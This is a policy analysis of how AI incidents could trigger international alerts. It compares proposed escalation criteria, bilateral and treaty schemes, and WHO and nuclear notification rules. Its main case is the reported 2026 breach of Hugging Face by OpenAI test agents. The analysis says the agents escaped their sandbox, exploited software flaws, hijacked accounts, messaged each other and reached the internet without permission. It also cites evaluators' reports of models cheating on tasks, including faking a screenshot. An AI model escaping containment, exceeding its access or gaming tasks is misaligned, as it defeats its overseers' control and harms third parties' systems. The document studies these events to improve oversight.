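Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the short list is justified because there is little time to intervene in such cases and no single party can see the whole path from the event to the harm. But while a laboratory can confirm smallpox, deciding what counts as "expert-level" help takes judgement, and the developer would often be the one deciding.

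Criterion 4 is adapted from DORA. Every month, a bank must look for incidents that share an apparent cause. If such incidents within a six-month period would together count as major, the bank must treat them as one major incident. In the AI version, officials would look for related incidents over shorter periods of about 30 days if the link is technical, such as the same model or dataset, 60 days if the kind of use or user is the same, and 90 days if unrelated models behave in the same way.

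Suppose chatbots from three companies each persuade a few users to stop taking their medicine. Each developer can match technical causes in its own records, but only a central body that receives reports from many developers could spot the pattern across companies.

For criterion 5, the official chooses from ten categories of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to privacy or democratic norms, and rates the harm on a five-level scale. A rating of Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic) in any one category is enough to escalate. The scale defines some levels of harm between the EU's loosely defined "serious" harm and SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. DORA sets more exact thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

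Under criterion 6, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate. If harm has not yet been confirmed in two countries, the official considers whether it is still spreading, and whether it spreads through shared software, people copying a technique or AI systems interacting. If the path crosses a border, the official escalates when another country must act to contain the harm or when the harm is irreversible. In other cases of cross-border spread, an alert is enough.

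Read literally, this criterion sets no minimum severity. If a chatbot's wrong tax advice led to a small fine for one person in France and another in Belgium, it would have caused confirmed harm in two countries. Officials would need to add their own severity threshold, or they would escalate minor faults in almost every widely used product.

The official should also consider whether the affected country can cope, which is hard to judge during an emergency. Parties to the IHR report every year on 15 capacities, using 35 indicators. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar self-assessment for AI, so that an official would already know which countries lack investigators or technical staff.

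Criterion 7 covers damage that has stopped spreading but that nobody can fully repair. The official asks in turn whether anyone can halt the process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the earlier technical state, and whether society can recover. At each stage the official estimates *D*, the share of the change that is permanent, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Early on, the official uses the highest value that fits the evidence, because downgrading an incident too soon may mean losing the chance to respond.

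The team also gives a formula for the total damage, *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*<sub>r</sub>. *C* is the cost per victim, *N* the number of victims and *C*<sub>r</sub> the cost of reaching a new stable state. If a faulty AI update damages the records of 200 clinics at a cost of $50,000 each, and 30% of the damage is permanent (*D* = 0.3), then *C* × *N* × *D* comes to $3 million. The formula is only background, and the outcome at this step depends on whether the permanent damage has consequences abroad.

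A near miss leads to an alert under criterion 8 if it would have reached Level 4 or 5 and if other developers' systems, or systems in other countries, could plausibly fail in the same way.

### Ten incidents, three outcomes

The team tested the flowchart on ten incidents, nine of them from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. They escalated five, classified two as alerts and discarded three.

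| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | 5 |
| Grok produces sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | 6 |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | 6 |
| Russian influence campaign using AI | Escalate | 5 |
| Poisoning of AI training data with Russian disinformation | Escalate | 5 |
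| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | 8 |
| AI agent defames a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | 8 |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | 1 |
| Reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI does not warn police before a Canadian school shooting | Discard | 1 |

The espionage case shows how an incident escalates. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a hacking group linked to China was using its coding tool, Claude Code, against critical infrastructure in several countries. The AI did much of the work on its own, from reconnaissance to data extraction, with people intervening only at key points. The AI's role was well documented, which satisfies criterion 1, and the system was in scope. None of the immediate triggers applied, because Anthropic kept control of its model and disrupted the campaign. The team found no earlier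 pattern, but rated the harm to infrastructure and privacy at Level 4, so the incident escalated at criterion 5.

The Moltbook case reached a later step in the flowchart. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz took less than three minutes to get into a database that Moltbook had left exposed. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens. An intruder could have used the tokens to impersonate AI agents, some of which were authorised to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours. The team had only low to medium confidence that this was an AI incident, because it could also be classed as an ordinary security failure.

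The team found no immediate trigger or earlier pattern, and put the actual harm at Level 2 or 3. They also answered no to criteria 6 and 7. But a criminal could have caused far more damage, and other agent platforms might have the same weakness, so the result was an alert. The answer to criterion 6 is questionable, because the team had already accepted that privacy was harmed, and 35,000 users of an internet platform presumably live in more than one country. On a literal reading of that criterion, the incident should have escalated.

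In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up an alleged plot to use ricin and seized chemicals for making it. The team discarded this case at the first question because the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that AI had helped. If investigators had confirmed that a chatbot gave expert help, the case would have been escalated immediately under criterion 3.

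The police and the AI company have the evidence that would settle the matter, a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. Under Criterion 1, officials should keep a case open when they have little confidence either way, so discarding this one looks hasty. Gomez and colleagues themselves mention a possible "hold for investigation" status for such cases.

### How much weight the test can bear

The people who designed the flowchart also chose the incidents, answered the questions and judged the results. They picked the incidents to cover many kinds of risk, including awkward ones, so the share that escalated does not indicate how often real incidents would. Two of the five escalations overlap, since the data poisoning was part of the Russian campaign. Nobody outside the team decided in advance what the right answers were, so the test can expose confusion in the criteria but can't show that they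 are accurate.

Applying the criteria to ten cases exposed confusion. The team discarded the Gaza case because it was military, although criterion 2 excludes no field of use and they considered the case the most severe of the ten. They suggest that officials could at least record such incidents or refer them elsewhere. Their explanations of the Grok case also conflict. In one passage it meets the severity criterion, but in another neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached Level 4, and both incidents escalated because they had spread across borders. Officials in different countries will probably disagree too if the designers themselves can reach two answers.

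The team found a deeper problem with psychological harm. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm of this kind has no clear beginning or end and occurs wherever people use the product, so criterion 6 is always met. Escalation would therefore be permanent and would soon become meaningless. The team proposes an approach from banking, where fraud is constant and regulators watch for losses above an agreed level. For chatbots, governments and developers would first have to agree on what to measure and what rate is normal.

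The answers can also change with time, as the Hugging Face break-in illustrates. Before OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind the intrusion, it could hardly have confirmed that it could stop them, which would meet the third immediate trigger. Once OpenAI had stopped the tests, an official might have answered no, and the result would have been an alert at most. But OpenAI could not have reported a loss of control it had not yet noticed, and Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion, did not know whose agents they were.

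Gomez and colleagues call for exercises with policymakers, developers and the public. A more independent test would not be hard to arrange. Officials from several countries could receive the same ten files, answer the questions separately and compare results.

### Why current rules miss incidents

The comparison with SB 53 and the EU AI Act is more convincing than the test, because anyone can check it against the laws. Gomez and colleagues found three faults in how the laws define a reportable incident. They also found that definitions and data are missing, which would undermine even well-drafted rules.

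Most of the rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights until the theft leads to death or injury, and the developer may never learn what the thief did with them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is better on this point because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches also covers stolen weights.

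Under the Code, developers report near misses mainly as background to a serious incident, and the information may arrive in a final report up to 60 days after the developer has resolved that incident. If nothing serious has happened, there is no incident report in which to include them.

The team uses the Canadian shooting to illustrate the danger of waiting. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not tell the police because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The example is odd because the team's own flowchart excludes the case at criterion 1, on the ground that AI did not help cause the shooting. A company's failure to pass on a warning may need a separate rule.

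The laws also apply to incidents one at a time. Thousands of people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, and Grok produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Each image might rate only Level 2 or 3, and none looks like an international emergency on its own. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident, the EU AI Act has no rule for adding up smaller ones, and neither law has an equivalent of DORA's six-month period.

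Some legal thresholds are too vague to apply in a hurry. To apply the fundamental-rights part of the EU definition, for example, an engineer on a night shift would have to know which obligations are relevant, what would breach each one and how a breach would show up in the company's data. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree on measurable substitutes beforehand. Numerical thresholds have drawbacks too. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people is easy to apply, but it excludes an accident that kills 50.

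Finally, the people who must decide often lack the information they need. Developers have records of what their models did but rarely see the victims, and journalists who find victims cannot see those records. More than a third of recent incidents have no known developer. The team traced the Russian campaign through four incidents in the AI Incident Database, three of which left no meaningful sign in any AI developer's systems. A French government agency, journalists and independent auditors made the connection.

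To spot a pattern, officials would need access to several companies' reports, even if they knew exactly what counted as one. California's anonymised yearly summary will not help them much.

### Who would receive the reports?

Three other proposals address institutional arrangements. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* is a short plan for exchanges between the two governments, with a 48-hour deadline. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* collects recommendations from a closed meeting of experts in London in December 2025. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas examine the case for a global treaty.

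| Proposal | Who reports | Who receives | Do unofficial sources count? | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight criteria | Mainly AI developers | Not specified | Yes, through public incident databases | Not specified |
| 48-hour scheme | Governments | The other government, with a joint working group | No provision | No provision; reports are confidential |
| London recommendations | Companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society | National databases, regulators and shared repositories | Yes, including whistleblowers and the public | Intermediaries share anonymised or combined reports |
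| Framework convention | For the treaty or a protocol to decide | Possibly a treaty secretariat | For the treaty or a protocol to decide | For the treaty or a protocol to decide |

### A 48-hour deadline

Under the 48-hour scheme, each government should report an incident in which an AI system causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person;
- economic losses of more than $200,000;
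- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or its disruption for over an hour.

The message would go through existing secure contact points. It would describe the model, the failure and its effects, whether anyone had contained the failure, and what would happen next. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports, and an international institute might eventually take over coordination.

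The plan evidently predates the US-China channel of September 2026 and would supply much of what that agreement lacks, but its thresholds and deadline need more work. The financial threshold is $200,000, compared with $1 billion in SB 53. One online shop could lose more than that in an afternoon, so the two governments might exchange notices every day. But a single death would not count on a plain reading. The deadline also runs from the incident rather than its discovery. After Hugging Face found the intruders, OpenAI took days to connect them with its own tests, so the deadline could have passed before the company knew it had anything to report to Washington.

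The main objection is that rivals who distrust each other will not admit their failures. To address this, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* proposes that reports be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. The IAPS design is voluntary for similar reasons. Voluntary reporting makes the scheme easier to join, but a deadline has little effect if a government can choose not to report. Another difficulty is that the working group's members would be reading about their competitors' failures. If a newspaper revealed an incident first, the scheme would give the other government no right to an explanation.

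### Linked national systems

The London meeting brought together 36 people from 12 countries, including staff of AI companies, government institutes and international organisations. Their recommendations had notable support but did not represent a consensus. Under these recommendations, governments would set up national incident databases, as India has announced it will, and require reports from companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society. International organisations would add shared repositories and secure channels for incidents that affect several countries.

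For sensitive material, the recommendations include trusted intermediaries, like the information-sharing centres that companies already use in cybersecurity. A company could report a failure to the intermediary, which could then warn others without naming the company. Such a warning would have been useful to Anthropic, which searched its own test records only after OpenAI had gone public. But an anonymous warning is harder to check, and a foreign government with questions would not know which company to ask.

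These recommendations give unofficial sources a larger role than the other proposals do. Members of the public could report harm to regulators or incident databases. Whistleblower laws would cover dangers that have not yet caused harm, and would void any confidentiality agreement that a company used to stop staff from telling the competent authorities. An engineer in San Francisco could safely write to an American regulator, but writing to a safety institute in London might still be risky, depending on how legislators defined a competent authority.

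Participants also worried that companies would stay quiet if the law punished those who report, and might send poor reports just to comply if it merely compelled them to report. A voluntary system would miss serious harm that companies prefer to hide. The Future Society recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. It also wants developers to be protected from competition law so that they can discuss safety failures with each other.

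Most participants in London favoured common international practices for handling incidents. Some argued that without them companies would exploit jurisdictions with the weakest rules, and some incidents would not be covered by any country's rules. Others warned that common standards would be hard to achieve because countries differ in their risk tolerance, institutions and politics. The recommended approach is "interoperability rather than uniformity", in which each country keeps its own law but can exchange reports with the others.

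Gomez and colleagues similarly propose that countries use the same questions but set their own thresholds. Both proposals make agreement easier, but a country may not learn of foreign incidents it would consider serious. For example, if Japan escalates at Level 4 and the United States only at Level 5, Japan may not be told about a Level 4 incident in California.

### A framework convention

A framework convention is a treaty that governments complete in stages. They first agree on goals, broad duties and permanent bodies, usually a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. They add the details later in separate agreements called protocols. The 1992 UN climate convention is an example.

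In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed such a treaty for AI in a discussion paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. According to Villalobos and Maas, it would have three purposes: to share the benefits of AI, reduce severe global risks, and ensure that the world can make legitimate and effective decisions about AI's future. An alert system would fit under the second. The convention could create the receiving body, and a protocol could set the triggers and deadlines.

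The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. Villalobos and Maas point out that it makes exceptions for private actors, national security, defence and activities before deployment. Those exceptions might well exclude an accident during a company's internal tests, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Countries outside the Council of Europe had little part in the negotiations, and many may not join.

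Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid framework convention, in which the first treaty already contains specific duties on the points where governments agree and leaves only the disputed ones for later. They accept that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and their design is meant to answer the usual complaint that governments sign them because they require so little. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach, with detailed rules on shipments from the start and a later protocol on liability. Villalobos and Maas also criticise proposals for new AI institutions that rely on loose analogies with existing bodies and give little detail on how to write the treaty.

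Incident notification looks like a good candidate for the specific part, since even the United States and China have agreed in principle to tell each other about serious incidents. But the Trump administration opposes binding global rules on AI. Governments that agree only on notification could sign a separate treaty on it, as they did after Chernobyl with the Early Notification Convention. That treaty also supports the case for a convention that governments can build on, because after Fukushima they widened the IAEA's role without closing the treaty's gaps.

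## Which parts of the health and nuclear systems would work for AI?

WHO's right to take an outside report to a government and ask for an answer would transfer best to AI, because an AI developer's records often contain the answer. Warning governments in confidence before telling the public would also work, with some changes. Relying on other countries to notice an accident, as the nuclear system does, would work only when an AI incident reaches somebody else's computers. Neither system is designed for warnings that could help an attacker, and software makers have better rules for those.

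| | Health | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence abroad | Infected travellers | Fallout | Traces on a victim's computers, or none |
| Who usually knows first | A hospital or laboratory | The plant's operator | The developer or the victim |
| Who must tell other countries | The state | The state | Nobody, apart from some duties inside the EU |
| Test for reporting | Four questions and a short list of diseases | A release that could matter abroad | Differs from law to law |
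| Receiving body | WHO | IAEA | None |
| Main risk of publicity | Lost trade and travel | Blame and public alarm | Lawsuits, and help for attackers |

### What outsiders can see

Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl, but no foreign government could detect a model deceiving its developer during training or a thief copying the model's weights. The comparison with nuclear accidents therefore fails for incidents like these.

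The comparison holds much better once an AI system has attacked someone, because the victim's computers usually record what the system did. Health emergencies are also less visible from abroad than one might expect from the famous outbreaks. The infection suspected in Irkutsk apparently never crossed a border, and WHO learned of it from the media. An alert system for AI would likewise depend on people who see part of an incident and are free to talk about it.

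Victims are in the best legal position to disclose an incident, because the evidence is on their own machines and they have no confidentiality agreement with the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described more than 17,000 recorded actions by autonomous AI agents and said the company had told law enforcement. The company did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

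Few victims could have investigated the intrusion as Hugging Face did. It found the intrusion with its own AI tools, then sent the attack records to commercial models for analysis. The models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model on its own computers. A small hospital might have recorded the same intrusion as an ordinary break-in by an unknown hacker.

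Journalists and independent researchers found earlier activity by the agents. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story from September, reports that researchers found the agents had hijacked user accounts and looked for vulnerabilities on the site as early as May. The findings were valuable to investigators but came four months after the activity, too late to serve as a warning.

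Cybersecurity agencies and the police can receive confidential reports without anyone breaking a contract, but they have said little publicly about this case. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. Fox Business's *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* shows only that the White House was following events after OpenAI's announcement. Officials may have known more than they said publicly.

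Outside evaluators know more about the models, but they mostly speak on terms agreed with the developer. A few months before the intrusion, the evaluator METR reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). One model, asked to update a web app, instead took a screenshot of a fake version. METR and Redwood Research later revealed the scale of the attack on Hugging Face, within limits OpenAI had set. An evaluator that published against a developer's wishes could lose access to that developer's models.

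American law may not protect that evaluator even if Congress passes the main bill on the subject, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and it went to committee. The bill covers a developer's employees and contractors. A researcher at an evaluation organisation usually falls outside it because their contract is with that organisation, not the developer, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

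Employees would do better under the bill, but it has gaps for them too. It protects someone who tells a regulator, the attorney general or Congress about a breach of federal law or a serious danger. Gitau and colleagues point out that it does not cover breaches of state law, so an engineer who reported a violation of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections. The bill also does not protect someone who goes public, even if other channels have failed. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), also has a section against retaliation.

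The European Union goes further, with a confidential reporting tool, run by its AI Office, for people who work with AI providers. The office normally tells the sender what it has done with a report within three months, or within six in exceptional cases. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The protection covers contractors and suppliers, but some member states may be slow to apply it, according to the explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu. An engineer in San Francisco could probably use the tool, but European law might not help her much if her American employer dismissed her.

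None of the main disclosures about Hugging Face is known to have come from a whistleblower. The closest was a remark by Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which warned about a type of accident but didn't report one. Herbert-Voss had worked at OpenAI on the danger that models would hack through their own infrastructure, and said the difficulty of that problem was one reason for leaving. Employees are nearly the only people who could report failures that never leave a company's computers, and many of them work in the United States, where their protection is weakest.

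### The company has the facts

The health and nuclear treaties make the state responsible for telling other countries about an incident. In AI, the state may not know that an incident is happening. During the Hugging Face intrusion, even OpenAI did not yet know what its agents were doing.

A government would probably learn of an AI incident from the company involved, much as it normally learns of an outbreak from a hospital and of a chemical spill from a factory. The larger difference is what officials can do next. A health ministry can send its own doctors to the ward and test samples in its own laboratory. Few governments have staff who could examine an unreleased AI model, and most have no legal right to see one.

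A company is easier to compel than a government. WHO can't fine a ministry that ignores its questions, but a government can usually order a company on its territory to answer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it for information. California's complaint about thin and redacted answers suggests that a subpoena doesn't guarantee a useful reply within days.

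*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes stronger government powers, based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. A developer would have to tell a government agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then examine the model and the company's documents, and require all relevant developers to improve their security. With such a law, verification could work better for AI than for health, because the government would often be checking a developer's conduct instead of defending its own.

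The government would still have to want to pass the answer on. It may see a leading AI company as a national asset and want to protect it, much as Chinese local officials wanted to protect a petrochemical plant. Sometimes the government will also be responsible for the incident, as the British government was when its own institute ran the test.

An AI version of the health rules would also need to specify which government to ask. WHO must consult the state where an event is "allegedly occurring", which for an outbreak means the country with the patients. An AI incident may involve a developer in one country, servers in another and victims in a third. The victims' government can describe the damage, but probably only the developer's government can get the company's records. Questions about an AI incident should therefore go to the developer's home state.

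### Rough questions would do for a first report

A laboratory can identify smallpox, and engineers can estimate a radioactive release in becquerels to see whether it reaches the top INES rating. AI has no comparable unit, and AI laws use terms such as "deception" and "loss of control", which Arnold and Llerena consider hard to prove. They add that officials often cannot tell whether an incident meets these definitions until they have the information a report would have given them.

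But an alert system can start without a precise scale. Japan took a month to give Fukushima its final INES rating, which was too late to serve as a warning. The four questions in Annex 2 of the health rules are much cruder, and a ministry can answer them when it knows very little. Three need hardly any change for AI: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, and whether it could spread to other countries. The fourth, about restrictions on travel and trade, could be changed to whether other governments might restrict the product.

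The Hugging Face intrusion would have been notifiable under the health rules' standard of two positive answers, although California did not consider it reportable. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented incident" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), and agents that could break into one company over the internet could do the same in another country. The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose would be more useful a day or two later, when officials decide how to respond.

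A threshold this low would bring in many reports, and what counts as unusual would change every few months as models improve. Arnold and Llerena accept something similar, since they want reporting to cover unexpected events and expect regulators to stop asking for reports on some kinds of event once the regulators understand them.

Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, a structured argument that the model is safe enough in certain respects. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone with no security training find and exploit a software flaw. Any event that weakened such a claim, including a near miss, would count as an incident, rather than only events on a fixed list.

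This definition would keep up with the technology, because each new model would have a new case, but it is less suitable for international alerts. A company that claimed little in its case would have little to report, and officials abroad could not compare incidents measured against different documents. Ortega's rules also apply only to models that the public can already use, so they would not cover the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion, which was an internal prototype. He notes, however, that developers could write cases for internal use as well.

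A shared form would help whatever definition is used. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and their categories of harm were hard to match with one another. The health rules would similarly have been much harder to operate if every ministry had used its own names for diseases.

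### Who would take the report?

WHO and the IAEA each have both member governments and experts. In AI, the safety institutes have the experts but no mandate to warn other countries, while the UN has nearly every government as a member but no procedure for AI incidents.

National systems for reporting AI incidents are also underdeveloped. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study also found clear gaps in exchanging risk information across borders and in joint exercises. The countries were not a random sample, and public information would not show confidential arrangements. Even so, an international office set up now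 would have few national offices to contact.

The EU's AI Office is the nearest thing AI has to a receiving body. The office takes confidential complaints from whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on other firms' models, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But it is an EU regulator, so governments elsewhere, such as Kenya's or Indonesia's, have no right to what it learns. And because it can fine companies, American ones may not want to tell it more than they have to.

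WHO's history suggests that an international body can act before it gets a mandate. WHO issued a global alert about SARS before its rules provided for one, and the IAEA called the Japanese authorities after the Fukushima earthquake without any explicit power to start an inquiry. Both could do this because they already had staff, contact lists and the habit of talking to governments. An AI body would need the same things before it could act without a mandate.

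A small AI office would not need to do all the technical work itself. Under the health rules, WHO must immediately notify the IAEA if a notification concerns radiation. The AI office could similarly receive reports, keep the contact list and ask a safety institute to test the model. The institute would still need the developer's cooperation, or a national law that required it.

### Warnings that help attackers

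The most serious difference between AI and the other two fields is that a public notice about an AI incident could itself do harm. A notice about plague doesn't help the disease spread, but one that explains how an AI agent got out of its test environment could help the next attacker do the same. It might also show competitors how the developer trains its models.

Security researchers have faced the problem for decades and have settled on a practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately, and the details become public after the maker has prepared a fix. If a flaw affects several products, a coordinating body such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all the makers, so that none of them publishes the details while the others' products are still exposed.

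OpenAI followed this practice in July, after its agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages that OpenAI ran on its own servers. OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker, JFrog, on 6 July and restarted its tests the next day. On 8 July, agents began using a different, previously unknown flaw in the same program to reach the internet.

Coordinated disclosure therefore worked as intended but did not prevent the intrusion. It is meant to notify a software maker of what to repair and does not alert other governments that AI agents have started finding such flaws and using them without permission, which was the more important news in this case.

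Some AI failures also can't be fixed with a patch on a known date, because the model learned the behaviour in training. Axios reports that OpenAI's training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident, because agents sometimes received a reward after breaking into parts of their environment. If the details were withheld until models stopped cheating, they might never be published.

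A sensible compromise is to disclose the event but keep the method secret for a while. To protect itself in mid-July, a government needed to know that agents were breaking in with credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and that uploaded datasets were one way in, but it did not need the code. Trade secrets are seldom an obstacle to such a warning, because it describes what a model did to other people's systems rather than how the company built the model.

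Organisations that receive reports about AI also do not normally share them. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, eight coordinate with other organisations, nine allow public disclosure and only three let the sender remain anonymous. Because sharing is not the default, a person who finds a weakness common to many models has to write to each developer separately. The FLARE-AI tool lets the sender fill in one form and choose which developers, coordinators and incident databases receive it. A government contact point could in principle be another recipient.

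### Does publicity deter reports or force them out?

Companies have good reason to fear publicity. After its announcement, OpenAI faced subpoenas, questions from several states and eventually a lawsuit from California. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that share information will attract more scrutiny than those that do not. When KQED wrote about the intrusion in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, which, as KQED notes, does not mean it had never happened elsewhere. A company lawyer might conclude that disclosure brings penalties, as a health minister could from the travel bans after Omicron.

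Yet publicity also got information out of OpenAI. The company announced its role on 21 July, one day after connecting its agents with the attack. By then it could hardly have kept its role secret, because Hugging Face had published its own account and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI's servers. After executives at other AI companies demanded to know how the models had behaved, OpenAI promised a technical report. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

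Earlier events at OpenAI took much longer to become public. In May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and on 5 July, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI described these events in its technical report in August.

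The contrast suggests that a company publishes more quickly when outsiders already have the evidence, but the cases also differ in other ways. The earlier events were less serious, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp their significance at the time. The day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI had also disclosed another case, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Nobody is known to have forced that disclosure, though outsiders could have seen the post.

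If this reading is right, publicity most discourages reports of incidents that only the company knows about, which are the reports governments most need. Alerting only governments at first, and the public later, would remove part of this deterrent, because a company could report a near miss without being named in the press the next day. It would also give defenders time to fix the flaw.

A state-only alert would need two changes to work for AI, however. First, it should describe the danger to all recipients but give details of an unfixed flaw only to people who can repair it. Some of the governments on the mailing list run hacking operations and could use those details in attacks, and a message to nearly 200 governments would probably leak. Health alerts carry less of this risk because hardly any government gains a weapon by learning where an outbreak is. Second, the alert has to reach companies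 too, since they run most of the systems at risk.

The other change needed is a deadline for the public alert. WHO's condition that other information about the event must already be public does little harm when patients and their families can talk. But under the same condition, the public might never learn of an incident recorded only in a company's logs. A deadline would restore some of the deterrent to reporting, but a company that expects publicity in a month has more reason to report than one that expects it tomorrow.

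### WHO's rules rewritten for AI

The author devised the rules in this table as an exercise, and no government or organisation has proposed them. They assume that a small international alert office exists and each member state has a contact point and a law that lets it question developers.

| WHO's rule | Version for AI |
|---|---|
| **Unofficial sources (Article 9).** WHO may use them, but must consult the affected state and seek verification before acting. | The office may use reports from victims, employees, evaluators, researchers and the press. It asks the developer's home state about them. If nobody knows the developer, it asks every state that hosts a developer of advanced models. It keeps the source's name secret unless the source agrees otherwise. |
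| **Verification (Article 10).** The state replies within 24 hours. | The state replies within 24 hours and passes the question to its developers, who have 48 hours to search their records. The office may also ask about earlier, similar events. |
| **State-only alert (Article 11).** WHO informs all states in confidence, with limits on what a state has reported itself. | The office tells all states what happened and how to protect themselves. It holds back a state's own report until the incident reaches another country or the developer cannot confirm that it is under control. Details of unfixed flaws go only to those who can repair them. |
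| **Public alert (Article 11.4).** WHO may publish a state's report if other information is already public and people need an independent account. | The same, but the office must also publish the fact of an incident within 30 days and the technical details once a fix exists. |

The next table applies these rules to the Hugging Face intrusion. The dates in the middle column come from the two companies' accounts. The right-hand column shows what would have happened if everyone had obeyed the rules and Hugging Face had shared its evidence with the office.

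| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the rules would have added |
|---|---|---|
| May | An internal team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Nothing, unless an employee writes to the office |
| 27 June to 6 July | Alerts at OpenAI; it reports a flaw to JFrog | Nothing, unless an employee or JFrog writes to the office |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its account | The office sends the evidence to states with advanced developers and asks whose agents these are |
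| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data | The US contact point replies and puts the question to American developers |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI, with no known link to Hugging Face | The developers' deadline expires; OpenAI recognises its own server in the evidence, and the office warns all states |
| 20 July | OpenAI makes the connection and tells Hugging Face | The office asks OpenAI, through the US government, about earlier events |
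| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | The office publishes its own notice |
| Late August | OpenAI's technical report describes the signals from May and June | Governments have known about them for weeks |

The rule on unofficial sources would have changed little, because Hugging Face had already published what it knew. The rule would have mattered far more if Hugging Face had been too embarrassed to publish and had instead written to the office in confidence.

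Verification is the step that would have changed the outcome. On 17 July Hugging Face had evidence that, according to OpenAI, included the name of an OpenAI server, but Hugging Face evidently had not realised whose server it was. OpenAI would have recognised the name but was not looking for it. Sending OpenAI the evidence with a direct question could have established the connection by 19 July at the latest.

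Other governments would then have learned two days before the public that the attack came from an American company's test and not a hostile state. The gain could have been larger if Hugging Face had written to the office as soon as it found the intruders, a few days before it published. OpenAI might then have stopped its agents before 19 July, when they broke further into its own research systems.

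Two days is a modest improvement, and the follow-up questions would have achieved more. A government that knew in late July about the signals from May and June would have understood, about a month before OpenAI said so publicly, that this was not an isolated accident. The office could also have used the provision in Article 11 that WHO should share information that might help states prevent similar incidents. Passing that information to developers could have prompted searches like Anthropic's at companies that had not thought to look.

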